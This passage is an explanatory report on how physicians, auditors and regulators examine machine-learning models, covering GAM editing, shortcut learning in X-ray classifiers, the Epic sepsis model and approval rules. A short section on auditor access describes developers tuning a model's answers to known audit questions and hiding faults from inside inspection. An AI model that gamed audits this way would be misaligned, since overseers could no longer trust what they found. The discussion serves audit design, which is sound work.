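Graphs and queries don't show why an effect exists. Caruana suggests that patients with chest pain or heart disease, like those with asthma, get care faster. But the input that the 2015 paper calls "history of chest pain" appears in the 1997 list as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the input does mean pleuritic pain, the explanation that heart patients are watchful may not apply to it. Before changing anything, a physician would want to know exactly what the hospitals had recorded.

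Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on what the model is being approved for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want the model to include it, since asthmatic patients who receive the usual care do die less often. A hospital deciding who should receive that care needs a model that leaves the effect out.

Deleting the asthma input before training can make the problem worse, because the model can then recover part of the effect from related inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where it is harder to recognise. In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) therefore advises keeping such inputs in the model. The asthma graph then captures much of the misleading pattern, and an expert can flatten the graph after training.

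### Physicians who edited the graphs

In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana says that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. He bases this on long experience rather than a count. If he is even roughly right, an approver who has found one such fault should expect to find more.

GAM Changer lets a physician correct these effects by redrawing an additive model's curves on a screen. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how two physicians on the research team used it. The program shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and among the patients affected, and records every edit so that users can review or undo it.

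On the pneumonia model, the group made three changes:

- They raised the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients.
- They smoothed a jump at 86, after which one more year of age had raised the predicted chance of death by 4.89%. They feared that patients just below the jump would miss care.
- They set the effect of asthma to zero. They called this a conservative edit, because asthmatic patients may really need a higher score than average.

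The first edit affected 28 patients in a sample of 5,000. It changed two correct predictions of survival to predictions of death, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

The second model predicted which children in a large hospital would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its data covered 26,564 patients. The physician who had trained it found that the predicted risk dipped when a child's temperature was between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors gave these children fever medicine and waited to see whether it worked before treating them for sepsis. A doctor who relied on the score could conclude that such a child was healthier than one with a slightly lower fever, so the physician flattened the dip. The physician also raised the risk for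 the lowest blood pressures. Many of those readings were probably measurement errors, but a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case.

#### Editing out something true

The group working on the sepsis model rejected an edit that would have smoothed its risk curve, which wobbled as the breathing rate rose above normal. The edit would have replaced the wobbles with a straight line, but it would also have removed a flat stretch between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at those rates without having sepsis, so the flat stretch probably reflected something true. A person who did not know these diseases could easily have made this mistake. The group instead used a tool that only prevented the curve from falling.

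Experts may also remove an effect they find plausible. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to try the program on a model that predicts loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One wanted a simpler relationship between debt and risk, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. Either change may be a reasonable lending policy, but an approver should record it as a policy, not as the correction of an error.

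Accuracy figures cannot show whether an edit was right. An edit affecting 28 of 5,000 patients can change overall accuracy by at most 0.56 percentage points, even if it makes all 28 predictions wrong. With effects like asthma, the test patients also received the same protective treatment as the training patients, so a model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous will match their outcomes less well. A sound repair and a harmful one can therefore both slightly lower measured accuracy. Following patients after the hospital starts to use the edited model would provide better evidence, and Wang and colleagues planned to do this with the sepsis model.

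#### Pruning a model of intensive-care readmission

Physicians in Münster, Germany, took a simpler approach and removed doubtful effects from their model. The model, described in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), predicts which patients will return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. The team used data from 15,589 stays, 5.7% of which were followed by one of these outcomes.

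A program first selected the most important effects from 1,423 possible inputs, keeping at most 80 curves and 20 heat maps so that people could review them all. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through the graphs one at a time. They described what each graph showed, checked it against a list of possible problems they had agreed on beforehand, and decided whether any problem was serious enough to remove the effect.

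| Model | Chance of ranking a returning patient above another | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves, before the inspection | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Final model, 67 inputs | 0.680 | 0.119 |
| Boosted trees | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Logistic regression | 0.587 | 0.092 |

The precision-recall score summarises how many of the patients flagged by the model actually return, and random guessing would score about 0.057. The final model's scores are uncertain by about 0.02, so the difference between the first two rows could be chance. The physicians' deletions reduced accuracy little or not at all, and the resulting model performed about as well as boosted trees, which nobody could have reviewed in this way.

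The score of 0.68 in the table is modest, and a physician could understand every curve in the model and still decide that it predicts too poorly to help with discharges. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested the method on American patients, where it again scored close to boosted trees. But they first retrained both models on the American data, so the test supports the choice of model type more than the particular curves the physicians had approved.

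The study does not show how many of the removed effects were false or how many false ones remained. It also did not compare the review with questioning. A program could have run sweeps on the boosted trees and given the physicians similar-looking curves, but deleting a bad curve from boosted trees is much harder. Whichever method finds the fault, an approver has a practical reason to prefer an additive model, because one effect can be removed without disturbing the others.

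### Image models that learned the hospital or the camera

An image classifier has no such curves for a physician to review. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, traces the classifiers' reliance on shortcuts to how researchers had assembled the data. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one set of sources and those of other patients came from another.

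This arrangement makes it very easy for a classifier to learn a shortcut. As with the jawbone rule, a classifier that recognises only the source of an image can pass every test drawn from the same collection and then fail at a new hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals, and performance fell sharply. The drop showed that the classifiers had a fault but did not identify it. They then made heat maps of the areas that influenced the classifiers. The maps often highlighted places with no lung tissue, including the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. They also trained a generative network to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, which revealed systematic differences between the two collections.

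A heat map was useful here because a marker in the corner cannot be a sign of pneumonia, whatever the classifier detects in it. A radiologist with no access to the classifier's internals could have formed the same suspicion by comparing the two collections. The radiologist could then have tested that suspicion with two queries per image, by covering the marker or pasting in one from the other collection.

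DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital does not prove that a classifier relies on signs of disease. The new hospital's images may contain the same shortcut. If staff there also X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for instance, a classifier that responds to the patient's position will still look accurate. An approver who relies only on results from outside hospitals could therefore miss a shortcut that examining the images would reveal.

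#### Dermatologists and generated skin images

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues extended the use of generated images in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*. They studied five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. A generative model altered each photograph until the classifier changed its answer, while keeping the picture realistic. Dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

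The classifiers responded to features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, but also to features that should not matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A classifier influenced by colour balance could diagnose the same lesion differently under different lighting.

This method combines both ways of examining a model. A specialist needs inside access because training a generator to change a classifier's answer usually requires the classifier's gradients. The dermatologist sees only pairs of pictures and the classifier's answers, which is a form of the one-input change test. The dermatologist also doesn't have to think of what to test, since the generator produces differences that he or she might never have suspected.

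However, the pictures need a further check because a generator may change the pigment, skin texture and lighting together, and the comparison does not show which change altered the answer. An approver can follow up by adjusting only the colour balance of ordinary photographs in any photo editor. The audit also gives little indication of how many patients a classifier would misdiagnose.

### The Epic sepsis model

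In the last case, an independent test exposed the weakness, rather than questioning or inspection of the model's structure. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, supplied a proprietary model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published the test in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

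"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan over about ten months. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The model gave a random stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it 63% of the time, while Epic's own figures ranged from 76% to 83%. At the alert level used in the study, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case.

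A physician who tried the model on a very sick patient and a healthy one would probably have seen a high score for the first and a low score for the second. The weakness was how often the model was wrong across thousands of ordinary patients, so finding it required cases with known outcomes, though fewer than Wong and colleagues used would have been enough. If a hospital runs the model silently and it flags only 33 of the first 100 sepsis cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 24% to 43%. At Michigan's rate of sepsis cases, collecting 100 would take about two weeks.

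Inspecting the inputs to Epic's sepsis model could have raised a different suspicion, because they included antibiotic orders, which doctors often give when they already suspect sepsis. A model that responds to those orders will appear to predict sepsis while partly repeating the doctors' judgement, too late to be of much help. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it.

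In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how the Epic model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. When they used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, which doctors request when they suspect a serious infection. An approver who receives an accuracy figure for a warning system should therefore ask when the model made its predictions and what the staff already knew by then.

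These results come from one university's hospitals, and a model can do better or worse elsewhere. They are also for the original version, so they do not show how well the revised model works after local training. A hospital considering the revised model would need to repeat the comparison on its own patients, counting only the warnings that came before the doctors acted.

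## What approvers say they need, and what approval rules ask for

Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic sepsis model before the University of Michigan published its independent test. Someone at each hospital had decided that the evidence for the model was good enough, but researchers have rarely interviewed the people who make this decision. Most interview studies cover clinicians who use a model after someone else has approved it. An approver should know what these users want, because a hospital gains nothing from a model that its doctors ignore. But unlike these users, an approver can't assume that somebody has already checked the model's accuracy.

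### ECG readers who put accuracy first

Machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, often print an automatic interpretation. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain about this software and newer AI that reads ECGs. They included emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists and general practitioners. Most said they did not need to understand how an algorithm reached its reading, as long as someone could guarantee high accuracy.

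One reason they gave was that doctors have no time to study a computer's reasoning in an emergency. One doctor said, "I actually want to know less." Another pointed out that current ECG software does not give explanations either, and a third said that experienced doctors also read tracings partly by instinct. The few who wanted explanations had reasons closer to an approver's. They hoped to learn an algorithm's weaknesses, or to reassure patients that doctors understand their machines.

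The finding is more credible because it did not favour the explainable ECG algorithm that Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues were developing. But the clinicians were answering a question about guaranteed accuracy, and no approver gets that guarantee. They called existing software "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned during their training to ignore it. One doctor remembered being terrified when a machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not see on the tracing.

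These clinicians had come to distrust the software after years of comparing its answers with their own, which is a form of questioning from outside. They could make the comparison because doctors can read an ECG unaided. Users of a risk model have far less opportunity to notice errors, because a physician cannot tell by looking at a patient that the risk of death is 12%.

The clinicians also liked a display that coloured the parts of the tracing the algorithm had used. One said the colouring "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws." This is a danger for approvers, because the colouring would make a wrong conclusion more convincing too.

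### Users of a surgical risk score

The VOCAL-Penn score estimates the risk that a patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) will die or deteriorate after surgery. It needs nine inputs and takes about a minute to calculate. For *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians about the score. Fifteen were liver specialists, and nine used the score regularly.

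Test results were an important source of the clinicians' confidence. One clinician trusted the score because it had proved more accurate than an older one from the Mayo Clinic. Another became more confident after seeing an external validation, a test on patients from health systems that had not supplied the original data. The clinicians also asked which patients' data the developers had used. The data came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients are mostly men, so one clinician wanted more evidence about women. An approver could raise the same concern from the documentation, without querying the score or reading its formula.

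Clinicians also wanted to understand the score, and they worried about black boxes in high-stakes settings where they would have to explain their reasoning. One felt confident because the score "includes the variables that I think would be relevant." That is a weak reason for approval, because a score can use all the right inputs and still give one of them the wrong weight. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment showed the problem when law students accepted a model whose description listed the inputs they expected.

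One of the score's inputs, the ASA class, also caused trouble in practice. It is the grade anaesthetists give to a patient's overall health, and a clinician from another specialty was unsure when to enter 2 rather than 3. An approver can check how much this matters by entering both grades for the same patient and comparing the predicted risks.

The VOCAL-Penn score is both tested and readable, so the interviews with its users do not show which quality they would give up if they had to choose.

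### Lung imaging and primary care

For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) spoke to six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, where hospitals were not yet using AI to diagnose lung cancer. Both groups wanted to see performance figures and wanted a person to make the final decision. One member of the public assumed that AI would have to pass tests like those for a new drug.

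Another wanted to hear that the AI had read 10,000 scans without a mistake, or that it was right 99.999% of the time. The second standard is much stricter. By the rule of three, 10,000 error-free scans support a claim of at least 99.97% accuracy with 95% confidence, while a claim of 99.999% would need about 300,000 error-free scans. An approver is unlikely to see a perfect record, and will usually have to decide how many missed cancers and false alarms are acceptable.

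A medical physicist in the group was more concerned about the training data. Specialists in Northern Ireland and France would outline the same structure differently, so a model trained in one place could look wrong in the other. The physicist also suggested using AI for something low-risk first. The physicist probably has the job closest to an approver's among the people in these clinical studies, but this is one person's opinion. None of the six clinicians was a radiologist, the specialist who would normally read the scans.

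Family doctors seem more concerned about transparency than the ECG readers were. Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, reviewed 32 studies and found that clinicians were sceptical of systems that did not explain their outputs and worried about who would be liable for errors. They trusted a tool more when they kept the final decision and when it had clearly improved care.

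The review is consistent with the ECG interviews because it excluded tools that only interpret ECGs or images. A family doctor may want an explanation from a triage system because its answer is harder to check at a glance. But Chan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies or count how many doctors wanted explanations. About a third of the studies also concerned generative AI, such as software that writes up consultations, and a doctor's doubts about a made-up sentence in a patient's notes are weak evidence about risk models.

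### Comparing the expert's expectations with the model

The interviews by Hong and colleagues are closer to the work of approval, but they mostly present the developer's side. Of the 22 interviewees, 17 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and only one was a medical doctor. The interviewees described what happens when domain experts examine a model.

Much of this work is comparing different people's ideas of how the model should behave. Before training, the expert says which inputs ought to matter and why. The developer and the expert then choose test cases where they agree on the right behaviour, and the developer returns with the results. The doctor in the study, who builds hospital models, held these meetings about every three weeks.

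When the model does something the expert did not expect, somebody has to decide whether the model or the expert is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that developers often judged this from their own understanding of the problem. A developer who believes in the model can therefore dismiss a sound objection as a misunderstanding. The expert is in a stronger position if the organisation requires their sign-off, because the developer then has to produce evidence.

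Participants disagreed about how much of the model people need to see. A user-experience researcher said that a model is usefully interpretable if people are able "to perturb it, to ask it questions", and that it does not have to be turned from a black box into a glass box. But most participants wanted better tools for understanding how neural networks reach their predictions. One, who worked on a model for intensive care, doubted that doctors would ever use it without explanations.

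#### Building an expectation into the model

One machine-learning manager had found a way to satisfy experts without asking them to read the whole model. The manager's team turned their expectations into constraints on training. Suppose an expert insists that better grades should never hurt an applicant. If a and b are identical applicants except that b has the higher grade average, the team trains a model that must satisfy

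score(b) ≥ score(a)

This guarantee holds for every such pair of applicants, while someone questioning the model from outside could test only some of them. The expert can understand the guarantee without understanding anything else about the model.

In the stroke experiments described earlier, requiring that unconsciousness never lower the predicted risk would have ruled out the most dangerous planted flaw. But such a constraint does not limit the size of an effect, and it does harm if the expert is wrong. For example, a rule that a higher body temperature must always raise the risk would hide the danger of a very low temperature.

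#### When trust in the developer replaces evidence

A data scientist in finance described spending years winning the trust of the company's audit, legal and compliance staff by giving them charts and explanations they could pass on to their superiors. In return, the team got more freedom to choose its models and less monitoring. This arrangement is understandable, but a team's good record is only indirect evidence about its next model, so an approver who trusts the team should still ask for the new model's test cases.

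### Rudin's case for readable models

The interviews show what people prefer, but not whether those preferences are right. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. The argument depends on the claim, mentioned earlier, that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when each input means something by itself.

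In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Rudin's team gained much more by reading the results, noticing problems in the data and correcting them. Another example concerns the reoffending tool COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
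2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Staff are also much less likely to make a mistake when using them. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance. Tests on carefully cleaned records will not show this difference.

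Readable models also help people who have information the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not realise this. A judge who doesn't know what is already in the score cannot tell how far to adjust it. A physician who has just learned something new about a patient has the same problem.

#### How much accuracy a shorter model is worth

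CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the amount of accuracy worth giving up to remove one rule. Suppose a list of three rules is wrong 33% of the time and a list of ten is wrong 30% of the time. The algorithm compares their totals, each the error rate plus λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.36 and 0.40, so it picks the shorter list. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.333 and 0.310, so it picks the longer one. An approver should have a say in this choice, because it determines how much accuracy is given up for readability, and patients or borrowers bear the extra errors.

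Rudin acknowledges that readable models can be difficult and expensive to build. Finding the best one is often a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. The work also requires experts in the field and analysts with skills that many organisations lack. Rudin argues that their time costs less than using a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

Rudin is less convincing about what people will notice. A network for reading X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine. Rudin says this problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even an explained one. The data scientists who accepted a spike in income at age 38 are a reason to doubt that.

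Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An approver can require this without waiting for a law. A hospital has little reason to accept a vendor's model that is harder to examine if it is no better than a readable one. But if the vendor's model would catch two more cancers in every thousand patients, the hospital would have to weigh that benefit against the difficulty of examining the model.

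### The case for relying on tested results

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposing side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that a method produces accurate results can matter more than explaining how. Medicine often accepts a treatment because it works, before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood.

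A convincing explanation can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because that seemed likely to prevent sudden death. A trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Similarly, a physician who finds every graph in a model medically plausible still needs to know how well the model predicts.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor that an individual prediction is right, and they recommend thorough validation instead. Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but would replace the model with a readable one. Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism of heat maps does not apply to a short list of rules that itself produces the predictions.

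The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with local equipment, record-keeping and patients. Also, drug trials measure what happens to patients who receive the drug, while most tests of models compare predictions with old records. The pneumonia models did well on old records even though acting on their predictions could have sent asthmatic patients home.

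A trial in which doctors acted on those predictions might have revealed the danger, but only after patients had been harmed. Reading the asthma rule revealed it before any patient was at risk. London's standard is therefore stronger when an approver has results from real use than when the only results come from records made under different treatment.

### Why auditors ask for access to the inside

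Casper and colleagues write about professional auditors, who may need to find faults that a developer has missed or hidden. They compare questioning a model from outside to evaluating software without reading its source code. An auditor working this way cannot examine the parts of a system separately. A hospital chatbot might refuse to recommend a dangerous dose because the language model identifies the dose as dangerous, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. If the vendor later changes the filter, the hospital may lose a protection it thought came from the model.

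Developers who know an auditor's questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination this way. Inside access makes such changes harder to hide and lets an auditor retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities reappear.

Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its planned AI law. It said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable if "performance" means an error rate, since training code does not show how often the finished network is wrong. An auditor who wants to know why the network fails, or whether somebody has tampered with it, has much less reason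 to accept the claim.

The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that inside access helps only auditors who can use it. In Liu and Yang's experiments, an AI auditor that saw only predictions found the same planted relationships as one that also had the weights. In AuditBench, the most successful tools for examining language models worked from outside. But Liu and Yang's clinical models were small, and nobody had designed their flaws to escape questioning. Inside access is more valuable when the developer has a motive to deceive.

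Vendors often refuse access because they fear that someone will copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk, including an interface that lets auditors run any analysis without downloading the weights, and secure rooms where they can work on the model. They also recommend that every audit report state what access the auditors had. A physician who cannot inspect a model can at least look for that statement, because a finding of no problems is weaker evidence when the auditor could only send the model questions.

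### Practical reasons for preferring one method

Questioning is faster when the approver already has a specific suspicion, because two well-chosen cases may be enough to confirm it. If the approver has no suspicion and the model has a few dozen graphs, inspection is faster. The time pressure that ECG readers described is less relevant here, since an approver decides once for thousands of patients and can reasonably spend days on it.

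Skill matters just as much. A physicist can write an impossible treatment request without knowing anything about neural networks, but some data scientists are uneasy about the tools for explaining such networks. One told Hong and colleagues in an interview that LIME gave very different results each time it ran. If specialists cannot get stable explanations from a tool, a credit officer should not have to base a decision on its output.

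Vendor secrecy often leaves approvers no choice but to question a model from outside. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are merely secret. COMPAS appears to be merely secret, since its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. The distinction is useful in negotiations because a confidentiality agreement can give an approver access to a secret formula but can't make a complicated network readable.

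An approver may also prefer a model whose faults somebody can correct. In an additive model, physicians can flatten one curve without changing the others. With a closed model, the hospital usually has to work around the fault. For example, if a radiotherapy department's model doesn't account for the jawbone limit, the department could send every request with jawbone in the target to a physicist, whatever the model's output. This protects patients but removes some of the benefit of automation.

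Finally, the approver may have to justify the decision after someone has been harmed. They can use a record of well-chosen tests to explain why they approved the model, but explaining why it predicted a low risk for a particular patient requires a readable model or a reliable way to reconstruct the individual prediction.

Lenders routinely face the second question because US law requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Bank representatives interviewed by Hong and colleagues also wanted reasons they could act on, such as a change that would turn a refusal into an approval. A credit officer therefore has more reason than a radiologist to insist on a model that shows what lowered the score.

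### What approval rules require

Approval rules put more weight on test results than on a readable model structure, and few require a domain expert's signature.

| Process | Test results | Structure | Who decides or signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Expected, usually before first use | Review of the design, with interpretability measures as one option | The bank, with no named signatory |
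| US framework for bank examiners, November 2026 | More for uses with serious consequences | Explainability is one risk factor | Executives whom the bank makes accountable |
| US medical-device review | Required | A description, but the model need not be readable | The regulator, after the manufacturer vouches for its submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Documentation, with access to the trained model as a last resort | The developer, plus an outside assessor for some products |
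| Radiotherapy commissioning | Required in the clinic itself | Not usually | A medical physicist |

#### US banks

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the guidance that American banks had followed since 2011. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the new text is more flexible and defines "model" more narrowly. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

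The new guidance does not count simple arithmetic or fixed rules as models if they have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A list of rules that an algorithm has learned from loan records would probably still count, because it was derived statistically. Being short enough to read would not by itself exempt it from review.

The guidance combines both ways of examining a model. A review of "conceptual soundness" covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For some models, the regulators say interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. "Outcomes analysis" compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. When a model's design depends heavily on expert judgement, the regulators also recommend outcomes analysis to check that judgement, so a credit officer's opinion about the right effects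 should be tested too.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validating it, but should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. When a vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret, the bank should still try to understand the model's design and development data, and monitor its results.

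The guidance is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance recommends that banks make clear who is responsible for each task, but lets them choose who approves a model.

#### Generative AI in banks

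The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can take actions such as starting a payment. In November, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that regulators previously called artificial intelligence, and it concerns ordinary business uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection.

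OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to the system's technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The same principle is sensible for hospitals, where a readable rule that automatically cancels appointments could need more testing than a large network that suggests wording for letters.

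Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework under which a bank could require a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it, or have the system monitored by someone with the power to intervene. Explainability is one of several factors in judging risk, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

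#### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-based medical devices by comparing each one with a device already on the market. The manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective, submit test results and a description of the software, and certify that the submission is truthful. The FDA does not require a model that doctors can read.

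Readability can still determine whether the FDA reviews a product. Under a law passed in 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, but a readable risk score may reach a hospital without FDA review. The hospital's own approver may then be the first person outside the company to examine it.

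FDA clearance does not guarantee that a model will work in a particular hospital. The patients it was tested on may have been younger than the hospital's, or scanned on different machines. A physician deciding whether to use a cleared model should ask for results from patients like the hospital's own. If there are no such results, the physician should run the model silently for a while, without using its output in patient care.

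#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must test these systems, document their design, and give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements, so an approver needs to check which already apply.

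For credit scoring, the developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it meets the requirements. Many medical devices also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under the Act, the body can examine the documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. If the developer's tests are inadequate, the body must carry out its own tests.

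Under the European rules, the assessor can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons. Casper and colleagues would give auditors this access much more readily. The European approach protects trade secrets and avoids inspections that might add little. But the assessor can't tell that the other checks are insufficient if a fault is hidden well enough to pass them.

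#### Radiotherapy commissioning

In radiotherapy, the person who signs is a domain expert. Commissioning is the testing a department does before treating patients with new equipment or software. For software that calculates radiation doses, a medical physicist compares the calculated doses with doses measured in a tank of water or a plastic model of the body, starting with simple beams and moving on to complete treatment plans. The vendor usually describes its algorithm but keeps the code closed, so the physicist's decision depends mainly on whether the calculations match the measurements.

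Machine-learning models make this harder because often no instrument can measure the right answer, such as whether a treatment request should have gone to a physicist or exactly where a tumour ends. The physicist can check the request model against the department's protocol. Organ outlines drawn by a model are usually compared with those drawn by the clinic's own specialists, who may disagree with one another by several millimetres. The physicist then has to decide how large a difference would change the treatment, and should record that limit before seeing the model's results.
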